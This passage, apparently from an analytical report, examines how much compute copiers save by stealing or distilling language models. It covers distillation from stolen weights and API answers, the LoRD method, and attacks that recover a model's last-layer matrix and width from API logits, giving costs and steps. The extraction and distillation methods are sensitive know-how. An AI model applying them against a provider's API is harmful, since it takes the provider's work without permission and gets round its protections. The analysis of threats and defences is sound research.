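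Panferov and colleagues say that the result takes 2 to 10 times less compute to train than comparable small models. Their FLOP figures are about half of what the 6ND rule gives, perhaps because they count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Nearly all the rows are off by the same factor, so the ratios still hold. The stated total for the family, 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, is also wrong, because the rows add up to 4.4 × 10²². Only the higher total fits their statement that the family took just under 12 percent of the compute used to pretrain the teacher.

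The saving depends on how much of the compute used for the teacher counts toward each student's total. The table shows how many times more compute each comparison model used, calculated from the published rows.

| Student and comparison model | Counting student training only | Adding a third of the teacher's work | Adding all of it | Average score, student and comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
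| 0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B | about 30 | about 10 | 4.1 | 51.8 and 52.2 |
| 1.5B and EuroLLM-1.7B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 56.7 and 54.0 |
| 1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 56.7 and 58.0 |
| 4B and SmolLM3-3B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 61.5 and 60.9 |

Someone who wanted only one small model would have to count all of the teacher's compute, as in the fourth column. Distillation then saves a factor of between 2.5 and about 4 in three of the comparisons. In the fourth comparison, the distilled model takes more compute than its rival but also scores better.

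Those scores are for base models. After post-training, the students fall behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 4-billion-weight student averages 0.473 on a set of multilingual tests, compared with 0.521 for Qwen3-4B. Panferov and colleagues note that the students have the same strengths and weaknesses as their teacher, which is weak at mathematics and at following instructions.

Some of the saving may also come from the data rather than the teacher. The 1.7 trillion tokens came from the last phase of the original Apertus training, for which the developers had filtered the data most strictly. None of the comparison models trained on the same tokens without a teacher, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of distillation from the benefit of good data. A thief who stole only the weights wouldn't have that data.

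Shrinking the stolen model itself takes much less compute. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces errors that lower the model's quality. Panferov and colleagues recovered most of the lost quality by training the compressed model on about 100 million tokens of the original's outputs, less than a ten-thousandth of what the students needed. At 4 bits per weight, a model of V3's size would take up a quarter of the memory it needs at 16 bits. The largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, so the loss of quality could be different for a model as large as V3.

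### When having a teacher saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues tested more systematically when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary training. They used students and teachers from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, with up to 512 billion training tokens. Their measure was each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. They fitted this formula to the results:

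L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of weights in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S is the loss it would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other letters are constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

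The middle factors describe what researchers call the capacity gap. A better teacher has a lower L_T, which helps the student, but its predictions are harder to imitate, which makes the rest of the formula larger. Beyond some point the second effect outweighs the first, and a better teacher produces a worse student. So the best model a thief can steal is not always the best teacher for a very small student.

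Distillation wastes compute if a developer needs only one student and has to pretrain the teacher first. Busbridge and colleagues found that if the teacher already exists, distillation is better than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up, because with enough data the student can get as good as its size allows without a teacher, while an imperfect teacher limits how good it can get.

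A thief doesn't need to pretrain the teacher, because the owner has already done so. Suppose a thief had stolen V3 and wanted to distill it into a model with 8 billion weights, using a trillion tokens. Training the student would take 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and running the teacher 7.4 × 10²², for a total of 1.2 × 10²³. The same compute would train the student on about 2.5 trillion tokens without a teacher, so the theft saves compute only if a trillion tokens with V3's probabilities train the student better than 2.5 trillion without them. If the thief had to pretrain V3 first, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to train the student on 71 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which distillation on a trillion tokens seems unlikely to match.

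The experiments don't show where the crossover is for a pair of models like this. Their largest model had about a third as many weights as V3 uses for each token, the text was all in English, and the students learned only to predict it. Models with a lower loss usually perform better on other tasks, but the formula doesn't cover the reasoning skills that R1 gained in post-training.

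## Experiments with a model's answers alone

Without the weights, a copier usually has to train on the teacher's text alone. Experiments since 2023 have tested how much of the teacher's ability a student can gain this way. Their results seem to conflict, partly because only the later experiments included the teacher's reasoning steps.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, a Stanford group turned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion weights, into an assistant for less than $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). They showed the teacher, OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003, examples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had it produce more. This gave them 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in API fees. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 chip-hours, and cost less than $100. The total excludes LLaMA's pretraining,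 which Meta had already paid for.

Five student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable, because the judges had built one of them and many of the tasks were ones where a fluent answer can pass for a good one, such as writing emails and social media posts. LLaMA also wasn't scored before the fine-tuning, so the result can't show how much the teacher's answers added. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which hasn't been the capital since 1974.

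### Style without ability

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the same idea more thoroughly, with ChatGPT as the teacher. Their students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. They collected ChatGPT answers that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, and trained on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. By the 6ND rule, the largest run took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one of the chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 could do in about ten hours.

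About 70 crowd workers compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70 percent of the best student's answers as equal or better. But increasing the training data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely changed the 13-billion-weight student's benchmark scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, or HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A later version of the study reported the same result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some scores fell below those of the original base model. Increasing the student's size from 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, however, steadily improved the results.

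The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on 150 million tokens also did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for plain LLaMA and 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when asked a second time. Nearly all the student's answers had an authoritative tone, including the wrong ones.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and trained separate student models on them.

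| Student | Before | After general conversations | After 6,000 similar questions | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. It can't have learned many of the missing facts from 6,000 short answers, because most of the test questions are about other things. More likely, the training taught it to produce facts already stored in LLaMA, in the short form that the test requires. Only exact matches count, so a correct fact in the middle of a chatty paragraph scores nothing, which could explain much of the drop after training on conversations. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between conversational data and the benchmarks. Format explains the flat MMLU scores less convincingly, since those questions are multiple choice.

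They concluded that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use them. If that's right, a copier with a weak base model saves the expense of writing good training examples but still has to pay for better pretraining. But they thought that if two companies had equally good base models, one could easily mimic the behavior of the other's model.

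The study had limits that mattered later. The researchers used only plain fine-tuning on ordinary replies, and noted that using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning, or choosing the questions more cleverly, might work better. ChatGPT also didn't write long reasoning traces in 2023, so the study couldn't test training on them.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with students it had made by fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models on R1's output, including full traces. It ran no reinforcement learning on the students. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. DeepSeek also released a Llama student with 70 billion weights.

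The training data consisted of about 800,000 samples, apparently the same 4.3-billion-token set that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 itself. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 600,000 of the samples contain reasoning. To produce these, DeepSeek had a model attempt each problem several times, kept only the correct attempts, and discarded any that were hard to read or switched between languages. Mathematics makes up about half of the set and programming a quarter. The set has almost 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues used in their largest run.

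According to DeepSeek, all of the students beat the assistants that Alibaba and Meta had made from the same model families. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small commercial reasoning model, on programming and mathematics. These gains go well beyond a change of style. But DeepSeek also started from better base models than LLaMA, used far more data, and filtered for correct answers, so the gains can't all be due to the traces.

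Training the 32-billion-weight student for one pass over 4.3 billion tokens takes 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the efficiency of V3's pretraining, that is about 680 chip-hours, or $1,400. An outsider would pay $43,000 for that many tokens at the hypothetical price of $10 per million, plus the price of the failed attempts. The outsider would also need an API that shows the traces, which providers often hide as a defence.

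### Why traces beat reinforcement learning on small models

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to small models and reports that the distilled models did better. This experiment comes closer to measuring a compute saving than anything in the 2023 studies, because it compares copying with another way of improving the same kind of model.

The training method gives a likely reason. For each question, DeepSeek's algorithm has the model write a group of answers, 16 in R1's case, and gives answer i a reward r_i. The algorithm then strengthens or weakens the answer according to its "advantage":

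A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so every r_i equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. This happens to a weak model on most hard problems, while a trace from a stronger model gives it a complete solution at once.

To estimate roughly how much compute this could save, suppose a student with 32 billion weights has to find 600,000 correct solutions by itself. Assume that each attempt takes 5,355 tokens (the average in DeepSeek's set) and that every problem is equally hard.

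| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance that all 16 attempts fail | FLOP to find 600,000 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.6% | 7% | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 1% | 85% | 2.1 × 10²² |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The first row uses R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning. At that success rate, the search takes only slightly more compute than the fine-tuning. In the last row, it takes almost two thirds of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Real training would waste less, because the student improves as it goes and can begin with easy problems. Still, the value of a teacher's answers depends heavily on how often the student would have found them on its own.

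DeepSeek's comparison leaves the size of the saving uncertain. DeepSeek tested its own recipe for reinforcement learning, and a better recipe for small models might narrow the gap. The distilled students also depended on a teacher that DeepSeek had already trained.

### A thousand examples or a million

A student may need far fewer traces than DeepSeek used. *s1* (2025) used a Google reasoning model as the teacher, gathered 59,000 samples and cut them to 1,000. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which re-examined the work, agrees that fine-tuning on these 1,000 questions and traces can produce strong reasoning performance.

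At the average length of DeepSeek's samples, 1,000 traces would hold about 5 million tokens. The ChatGPT imitators had already stopped improving at 25 million, so the quantity of text can't be the main reason why reasoning students do better.

The s1 model also scored higher when it reasoned for longer, a pattern called test-time scaling. The researchers controlled the length by cutting the model off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when it tried to stop. The re-analysis found the same pattern in models that hadn't been through distillation, so the pattern isn't evidence that the student learned something from its teacher. Most of it came from the cut-offs, because a model that has to stop early gives worse answers. The student's higher accuracy after training on traces is still evidence that distillation improved it.

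Developers nevertheless use much larger sets. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says typical fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts with high-quality answers, close to the number DeepSeek used. This suggests that gains continue well past 1,000 examples, but the evidence is indirect because developers also want their models to answer many more kinds of question than a mathematics test contains.

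The choice of teacher also matters. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) worked on recipes for this kind of data in *OpenThoughts*, and the developers of Olmo 3 used the results. According to Lambert, both projects have struggled to switch to the strongest available models as teachers, and the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. This fits the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured, where a better teacher can be harder to imitate. So a copier with access to the best commercial model may gain little over one who learns from a free model.

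### Teaching or eliciting

In several of these experiments, the traces may only have brought out a reasoning ability that the base model already had. If so, distillation may save less compute than the results suggest, because a company could perhaps bring out that ability without any teacher. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only brings out existing ones.

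R1-Zero shows that this can happen in a large model. It started from V3's base model and was trained without reasoning traces from a teacher, with a reward only for correct answers in the right format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and during training it began to check and revise its own work. The small number of examples in s1 also suggests elicitation, because a thousand solutions cover very little mathematics but might be enough to get a model to work slowly and check its steps.

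The failure of direct reinforcement learning to match distillation on small models is weaker evidence than it looks that the student lacked the ability beforehand. If the student succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, an algorithm that makes 16 attempts per question will rarely produce a success to learn from. Whether such a student "already had" the ability depends almost entirely on the definition, but finding it without a teacher takes an enormous amount of compute.

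The comparison with reinforcement learning changes both the training method and the source of the solutions, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would train two copies of one student on the same problems, one on the teacher's correct solutions and the other on correct solutions the student had found itself. Any difference between the copies would then come from the teacher, and the FLOP spent finding the student's own solutions would be a direct measure of the compute saved.

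### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student model trained on a teacher's text learns to predict each token from preceding text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to recover from. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes this as a mismatch between the prefixes in training and in use.

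On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to every token the student chose. As *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) explains, the training can treat the difference between the two models as a reward for each token:

A_t = log q(y_t) − log p(y_t)

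Here y_t is the token at position t, and p and q are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to it, given the question and everything the student has written so far. If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.9, the reward is about +0.6, and the student becomes more likely to write that token again. If the teacher assigns it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3.

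On-policy distillation should take fewer tokens than reinforcement learning, which may give an answer of 5,000 tokens a single reward for being right or wrong. On-policy distillation scores each of the 5,000 tokens, and those scores can show which step went wrong. It should also take fewer tokens than training on the teacher's text, because it corrects mistakes the student makes. But it uses more compute per token. If both models have N active weights, the student uses 2N FLOP to write a token and 6N to train on it, and the teacher uses 2N to read it. The total is 10N, compared with 8N when the teacher writes the token and the student trains on it. On-policy distillation therefore uses less compute than training on the teacher's text only if it cuts the number of tokens by more than a fifth.

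The student's answers change with every update, so a copier can't collect the data in advance and needs access to the teacher until training ends. The student must also be fairly good from the start, as *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* notes. A developer would probably fine-tune on the teacher's text first and switch to this method later.

Most outside copiers can't get the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, because the API returns only a written reply. On-policy distillation uses those probabilities, so it mainly benefits copiers who hold the weights, whether stolen or published. Yet the method needs very little information from the teacher. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a model with four specialist teachers, explains that the teacher only has to supply one number per token, without scores for the rest of the vocabulary.

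### Several teachers at once

In 2026, developers began to use on-policy distillation to merge several specialist models into one. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) credits Ma and colleagues with a version that picks the teacher by subject, so that a mathematics question goes to the mathematics specialist. The student minimizes

L = average over questions and answers of (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ q_{d(x),t})

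where |y| is the length of the student's answer, d(x) is the subject of question x, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities p_t are from those of the chosen teacher. Multi-teacher distillation uses the same reward per token as the version with one teacher, and only the source of q changes.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes one such run in some detail. The developers first trained seven specialist models. The student then wrote batches of 512 answers, one per question, and the specialist in each question's subject scored every token. The developers gave no reward for correct answers, so the student learned only from the specialists' probabilities. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar method to medical risk assessment. The finished model runs without its teacher models, so the method adds compute only during training.

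The gains can be uneven across skills. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* argues that a single assigned teacher can't check whether its corrections are consistent with the other teachers' knowledge, and proposes having the specialist teachers evaluate the student's text jointly.

The main difficulty for a copier is that somebody has to train the specialists first, as Motif's developers did. A company with only a rival's written answers could use them to start training its specialists, but would probably still need its own reinforcement learning to make the specialists good enough to act as teachers. Lambert expects methods like this to make copied answers a smaller part of what goes into a finished model.

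### LoRD and very small query budgets

Most studies of extraction used training methods developed for image classifiers and other simple models. *"Yes, My LoRD."* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), a method designed for language models trained with human preferences. As in on-policy distillation, the student writes answers, but LoRD needs only text from the teacher.

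For each question, the copier has one reply from the teacher, y_T, and two answers from the student. The student takes a training step that moves it toward the teacher's reply. The algorithm then checks which of the two answers has gained more probability. It treats that answer, y⁺, as the better one, because it seems to lie in the same direction as the teacher's reply, and treats the other, y⁻, as the worse one. The student next learns to minimize

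−log [P(y⁺) / P(y⁻)] − clip(log [P(y_T) / P(y⁻)])

The first part makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The second does the same for the teacher's reply, within limits set by the clip function, and keeps the student from drifting toward its own preferences. When neither answer looks good enough, the algorithm uses the teacher's reply as y⁺.

Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher and Llama 3 with 8 billion weights as the student. They trained on two A100 chips and repeated each run five times. The table below gives translation scores in BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. It also gives the share of correct answers on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

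| Task | Teacher replies | Student before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After LoRD | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Czech to English | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| German to English | 16 | 0.130 | 0.302 | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| PIQA | 64 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.828 |
| TruthfulQA | 64 | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.408 | 0.414 |

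Ordinary fine-tuning closes about two thirds of the gap on Czech, German and PIQA. LoRD adds a little on Finnish and PIQA and almost nothing on Czech and German. On TruthfulQA, the results vary too much between runs to show any effect.

Llama 3 must have known Czech already, since 16 sentences are too few to learn a language from. The fine-tuning probably taught it to give a plain translation and stop. Another experiment in the study supports this. The researchers trained seven students from the older OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, on German and Russian. The larger students did better in German, but even the largest did worse in Russian than a student with 1.3 billion weights did in German. Liang and colleagues conclude that the student needs some basic knowledge of the task, for example from having seen Russian in pretraining.

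On PIQA, LoRD reached its best score with 87 percent fewer teacher replies than ordinary fine-tuning. This saves almost no money, because the replies are short and number only a few dozen. It doesn't save compute on training the student either, because LoRD has the student write and compare its own answers over hundreds of rounds. If the reduction held for harder tasks that need many thousands of replies, it would matter more to a copier with limited access to the teacher.

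Liang and colleagues also tried using the teacher as a judge, asking it which of two student translations was better. With 16 German questions, the best BLEU-4 score was 0.228, compared with 0.271 for LoRD. With 256 questions, the score fell to 0.05 or lower. They think the judge was often choosing between two bad translations, so the student had no good one to learn from. This would probably be less of a problem with a stronger student, but the result suggests that a teacher's judgments are a poor substitute for its answers when the student is weak.

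### From small students to leading models

Among the students in these experiments whose size is stated, the largest has 70 billion weights, and most have 13 billion or fewer. They usually learned from a much stronger teacher, so they had a lot of room to improve. A company whose model is already close to the best would be copying a teacher only slightly ahead of it. Its model may be better at imitating, as Gudibande and colleagues expected of companies with equal base models, but it also has less to gain. The percentages of the gap closed by students with 8 billion weights therefore can't be applied to such a company.

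The benchmarks also make copying look easier because they test mathematics and short programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek used such checks to discard wrong traces. On a long task, a single transcript from the teacher shows only one of many possible paths, and the student has to deal with the results of its own actions. Cursor spent much of its effort on environments for practicing this, which the teacher's written answers don't provide.

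Lambert thinks copied answers help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind. This is a practitioner's judgment, and he gives no measurements. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies have a large lead. Copied answers would get a model started there, but he says the company would still have to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning before its model came near the best open-weight ones.

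## Extraction experiments that recover parameters or save nothing

A student model trained on a teacher's answers has its own weights, and the attacker has to supply the compute to train them. If the attacker could instead calculate the teacher's weights from its answers, they would save as much compute as by stealing the weights. This works for very small models and takes almost no compute.

### Solving for a small model's parameters

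Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried it on the kinds of model that cloud companies then hosted for their customers. The simplest was logistic regression, which takes a list x of d numbers, such as facts about a loan applicant, and returns the probability p of one of two outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

The attacker chooses x and sees p, so the formula can be rearranged into

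w·x + β = log(p / (1 − p))

This is a linear equation whose only unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant β. After d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them. Extracting the models in the tests took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training.

For a neural network with 2,225 weights, the equations weren't linear and had no direct solution. Tramèr and colleagues fitted the weights by gradient descent, the usual training method, until the copy's outputs matched the original's. With 11,125 queries and 89 seconds on a laptop, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test inputs. This procedure is distillation from the teacher's probabilities. For a network of any size, the attacker has to train a student this way instead of solving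 the equations directly.

Later attacks recovered nearly exact weights for some small networks by measuring how the output reacts to tiny changes in the input. Carlini and colleagues explain why these attacks don't scale to commercial language models. Language models take tokens as input, and a token can't be changed by a tiny amount. The commercial models also contain components the attacks can't handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than those small networks.

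### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end, with the matrix W that turns h internal numbers into logits. If the attacker puts the logits from n different queries side by side in a table Q, then

Q = W × H

where W has h columns and one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, and H holds the internal numbers for the n queries. Finding h means counting the independent columns of Q. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the researchers computed Q's singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The first h are large and the rest are close to zero. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with an h of 2,048, the method put the drop at 2,047.

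The same calculation gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. The logits alone can't determine G, because a different W could produce the same logits if the internal values also changed to compensate. In a toy model with h = 1, weights of 2 and 3 with an internal value of 4 give logits of 8 and 12, but so do weights of 4 and 6 with an internal value of 2.

OpenAI's and Google's APIs let users raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the log-probabilities of the top few. The researchers could reconstruct complete sets of logits from many such replies. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models and confirmed all the widths they found.

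| OpenAI model | Width h | Cost of finding h | Cost of finding W, up to G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The study's headline estimate of under $2,000 to extract GPT-3.5-turbo's matrix applies only to the cheaper of the two versions. To keep the weights secure, the researchers didn't extract either matrix.

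OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack was ten times cheaper when an attacker could combine raised scores with log-probabilities, so they suggested banning the combination. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

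### How much of a model one matrix is

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had found this weakness independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They measured a width of at most 4,600 to 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed the true value was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would push the measurement up. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number of weights for each token.

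A model's width is useful to a competitor who wants to know how a rival builds its models, but it is a poor guide to total size. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and 671 billion weights, while LLaMA 65B has a larger width, 8,192, but less than a tenth as many weights.

The matrix itself contains h times l weights, which is a small part of any large model:

| Model | Width × vocabulary | Weights in W | Share of all weights |
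| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 512 × 50,304 | 26 million | 37% |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 × 32,000 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 × 128,256 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 × 129,280 | 927 million | 0.14% |

W's share of the parameters tends to fall as models grow. Doubling the width doubles the size of W but roughly quadruples the size of the matrices inside each layer, and larger models usually have more layers too.

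Suppose a copier trained a network of the same design around V3's W, keeping W fixed. W is used for every token and makes up about 2.5 percent of the weights active in training. Four of the six operations per weight would still be needed to run the layer and pass the error back to earlier layers. Skipping the other two would save 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.8 percent of V3's pretraining compute, worth about $45,000 at DeepSeek's prices. The real saving would be smaller, because the other layers would have to adapt to a matrix from a different network.

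Knowing a model's last layer makes it easier to recover the model's full probabilities, which could help with distillation. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, it cuts the number of API calls for each next-token prediction from 20,000 or more to about 800. Even at that rate, getting full probabilities for the 1.7 trillion tokens that the small Apertus models trained on would take over 10¹⁵ calls.

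### Attempts to go further

An attacker can narrow down the unknown G using the normalization step that nearly all current models apply just before W. This step scales the internal numbers to lie on a sphere, which W then stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the outputs determines W up to a rotation.

Finlayson and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the necessary outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, at GPT-4-turbo's prices, getting a more exact version of one matrix would cost over $16 million, nearly three times what DeepSeek reports for training V3.

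Fitting the ellipsoid is harder still. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed their program on widths of up to 256 and extrapolated to a typical model with 70 billion weights, which would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn that this estimate is rough, and they can't rule out a faster method. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) also describes the computing time as long in practice, but because it grows only polynomially, it doesn't provide cryptographic security. Both studies are mainly about using these patterns to identify which model produced an output.

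Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the layers before it aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) works out when recovering W is a well-posed problem, then looks one layer deeper. An attacker who had extracted V3's last layer would still have to recover 61 more layers.

### When the copier already has the data

Solving for a linear model takes little compute partly because almost any queries will do. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that separates two classes by the line y = αx. Any two points on the line reveal α. But if the line bends in places that have nothing to do with the task, a copier who doesn't know which part matters may need ten points or more. Large models may be more like the bent line, because they can behave differently on different kinds of input.

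Their experiments compared two things that can help a copier, data like the victim's own and a method for choosing further queries. One victim sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The other, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, classified how pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset relate to each other. In the basic attack, the copier queried the victim with a random part of the victim's training data and trained on the probabilities it returned.

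| Share of the victim's training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then let the copier query the victim with other material, such as unrelated photographs, random images or Wikipedia sentences. For the photograph classifier, a copier with 1 percent of the data improved by up to 50 percent, while one with half the data improved by at most 1.4 percent. A method that generates its own images did well without any of the victim's data, but it needed 20 million queries.

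They also tested why unrelated queries helped. They modified the victim models to give plausible but false answers whenever the models weren't confident, which happened mostly on unfamiliar inputs. The extra queries then lost much of their value, and some copies did worse than they would have without them. The change was meant to measure the effect and was not a practical defence, since strict settings also ruined the victim's accuracy on legitimate questions.

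The result that bears most directly on compute came from changing the labels. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the victim's full probabilities, on the victim's chosen class alone, and on the correct labels from the original dataset. All three reached nearly the same accuracy and, when the copier had 30 percent of the data, took about as long to train. The victim was simply a source of labels, and the copier saved no training compute by using it. (With very little data the probabilities did help. They were worth about 21 percentage points to a copier with 1 percent of the photographs plus random images, but only about one point at 10 percent.)

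A copier with plenty of suitable data could just as well buy labels elsewhere. Amazon's service would have labelled all 60,000 photographs for $2,400. The attack with 20 million queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than 0.012 cents. A copier with only 3,000 photographs could pay up to 80 cents for each, but this comparison is too generous to the copier, because using even 10 percent of the training data produced a much less accurate model. The researchers conclude that others often exaggerate the threat, except for data that is expensive to label, such as medical records.

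### Labels and written answers

Language models largely fall under that exception, so a model that serves only as a source of labels can still save an attacker a lot of money. A label for a photograph is one word that almost anybody can supply, whereas a label for a mathematics problem may be several pages of reasoning. At the hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a reasoning sample of DeepSeek's average length costs about five cents, close to what Amazon charged for labelling one photograph. If people wrote the 800,000 samples for even $20 each, the set would cost $16 million, compared with $43,000 for the tokens.

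However, copiers can also get answers from free models instead of people, which restores much of the original argument. R1 is free to download, and generating 4.3 billion tokens with it takes about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.01 percent of V3's pretraining compute. If R1's answers are good enough, using a commercial model as the teacher saves the copier almost no compute. The saving is large only for problems that the best commercial model can solve but free models and the copier's own models almost never can.

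The finding about data needs more adjustment for language models, because a copier can ask sensible questions without the teacher's training text. Alpaca's developers, for example, had the teacher write most of the questions as well as the answers. Shafran and colleagues saw a hint of this in their language task, where even random strings of real words made surprisingly useful queries. They think this is because such strings share many common words with the real data. Strings of random letters helped much less.

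But the copier still needs prior knowledge, which now comes mostly from a pretrained base model. In the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT as the teacher, a larger base model helped more than extra data. This fits the view that what the copier already has matters more than what it asks the teacher, though the later results with reasoning traces fit that view less well.

No experiment described so far repeats the comparison of labels for a strong language model. The test suggested earlier for reasoning traces compares a copy trained on a teacher's solutions with one trained on the student's own. Adding a third copy trained on a free model's answers would provide the missing comparison. If all three scored about the same, the commercial teacher's answers would have saved no more than the compute needed to produce either the student's or the free model's answers, whichever takes less.

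## Reported copying campaigns, 2024 to 2026

The largest set of written answers in the experiments so far was the roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. Anthropic says it saw more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba in three months of 2026. American developers have made similar accusations against Chinese rivals since early 2025, and three American security agencies joined them in September 2026. Most of the evidence is records that only the accuser can see.

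### OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek

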